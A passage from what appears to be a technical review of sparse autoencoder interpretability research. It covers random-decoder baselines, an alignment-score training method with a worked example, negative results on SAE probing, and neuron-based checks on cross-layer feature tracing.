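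The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs somewhat overstates how well the baselines did. The trained SAEs were significantly better on variance in all 30 comparisons, on concept detection in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

The decoder that stayed near its start could still change considerably, because each of its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction r. A direction could therefore become 0.8r + 0.6g, where g is a meaningful direction perpendicular to r, and reach a similarity of 0.6 with g. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn when each latent should fire. The fully fixed decoder is a stricter control, and it did clearly worse on causal editing.

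Comparing decoder weights across layers can also mislead. If the SAEs at layers 10 and 11 used the same fixed random decoder, every latent at layer 10 would have a perfect match at layer 11, whatever the model computed between them. Similar decoder directions are convincing evidence that a feature persists only if the two SAEs could have learned different ones, which is another reason to use different seeds.

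### Aligned training

Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more reproducible. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) starts from each latent's "alignment score", the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. In the common types of SAE, these scores cluster near 1 and near 0. Latents with higher scores were more likely to reappear in a second dictionary (correlation 0.65) and somewhat easier to describe (0.32).

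Their method forces every score to equal 1. It learns a free vector z and the decoder direction d, then calculates the encoder direction as

e = z + ((1 − z · d) / ‖d‖²) d

For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 0), then z · d is 0.6 and e is (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 0.32). The dot product of e and d is 0.744 + 0.256 = 1, so if the latent outputs 2d, its encoder gives that output a score of 2, before any offset.

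Brzozowski and Chung tested the method on one layer of Pythia-160M and one of Gemma 2 2B. On the Gemma layer, SAEs trained from two seeds had more similar decoder directions than with standard training, and the difference appeared early in training. The method also nearly eliminated dead latents, which made up about 20% of the 4K latents in standard ReLU SAEs. If the gains hold at other layers, they would raise the same-layer baseline and make real changes between layers easier to detect, but the researchers did not compare layers.

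Stability does not guarantee accuracy, since a method that learned the same wrong dictionary from every seed would be perfectly stable. Brzozowski and Chung also argue that the stability reported for Archetypal SAEs, an earlier remedy, was illusory because every run had the same starting point. A less demanding use of their work is to calculate alignment scores for an existing suite and check whether the latents that seem to vanish mostly have low scores.

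### Google DeepMind's negative results

Results on practical tasks have raised wider doubts about SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes did better and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritised fundamental SAE research "for the moment".

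*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs worked about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which apparent gains disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. The AxBench results on steering also support this conclusion.

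Google DeepMind nevertheless released the larger Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. McDougall and colleagues explain that their interests had shifted from new SAE designs to large-scale circuit analysis and debugging strange behaviour. The release is consistent with the earlier decision because the team still considered SAEs useful tools.

The negative results matter less for tracing than for detection, because they mostly concern tasks where researchers already know what to look for. Researchers can't use a probe for harmful intent to find out which other features are present at layer 10.

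### Neurons as a check on dictionaries

Studying neurons directly, an approach researchers made a case for in late 2026, avoids some of these problems. Neurons are part of the model, so they do not depend on a researcher's choice of seed, width or sparsity penalty. Cammarata estimated that most neuron poles have one main function, and Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If most neurons are interpretable, researchers can describe much of what each MLP does without training a dictionary.

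Neurons can also help to test a trace. Suppose a latent with decoder direction d seems to appear at layer 11. Each neuron in that layer's MLP adds

a × (w · d)

along the latent's direction, where a is the neuron's activation and w is the vector it writes to the residual stream. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5 adds 1.5. If the neurons together add a large amount whenever the latent fires, the MLP really did write in that direction. If neither the MLP nor attention adds much, the direction was probably in the stream already and the earlier dictionary missed it. The test needs a dictionary at only one layer, although in Gemma models it also has to include the normalisation after the MLP.

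The residual stream has no natural units of its own, so neurons do not remove the need for a dictionary there. Each neuron belongs to a single layer, so a list of active neurons does not show how many layers their outputs persist through. In the largest Gemma 3 model, inneratom-ai also needed hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, whereas a typical SAE describes one layer's activation with 100 latents or fewer.
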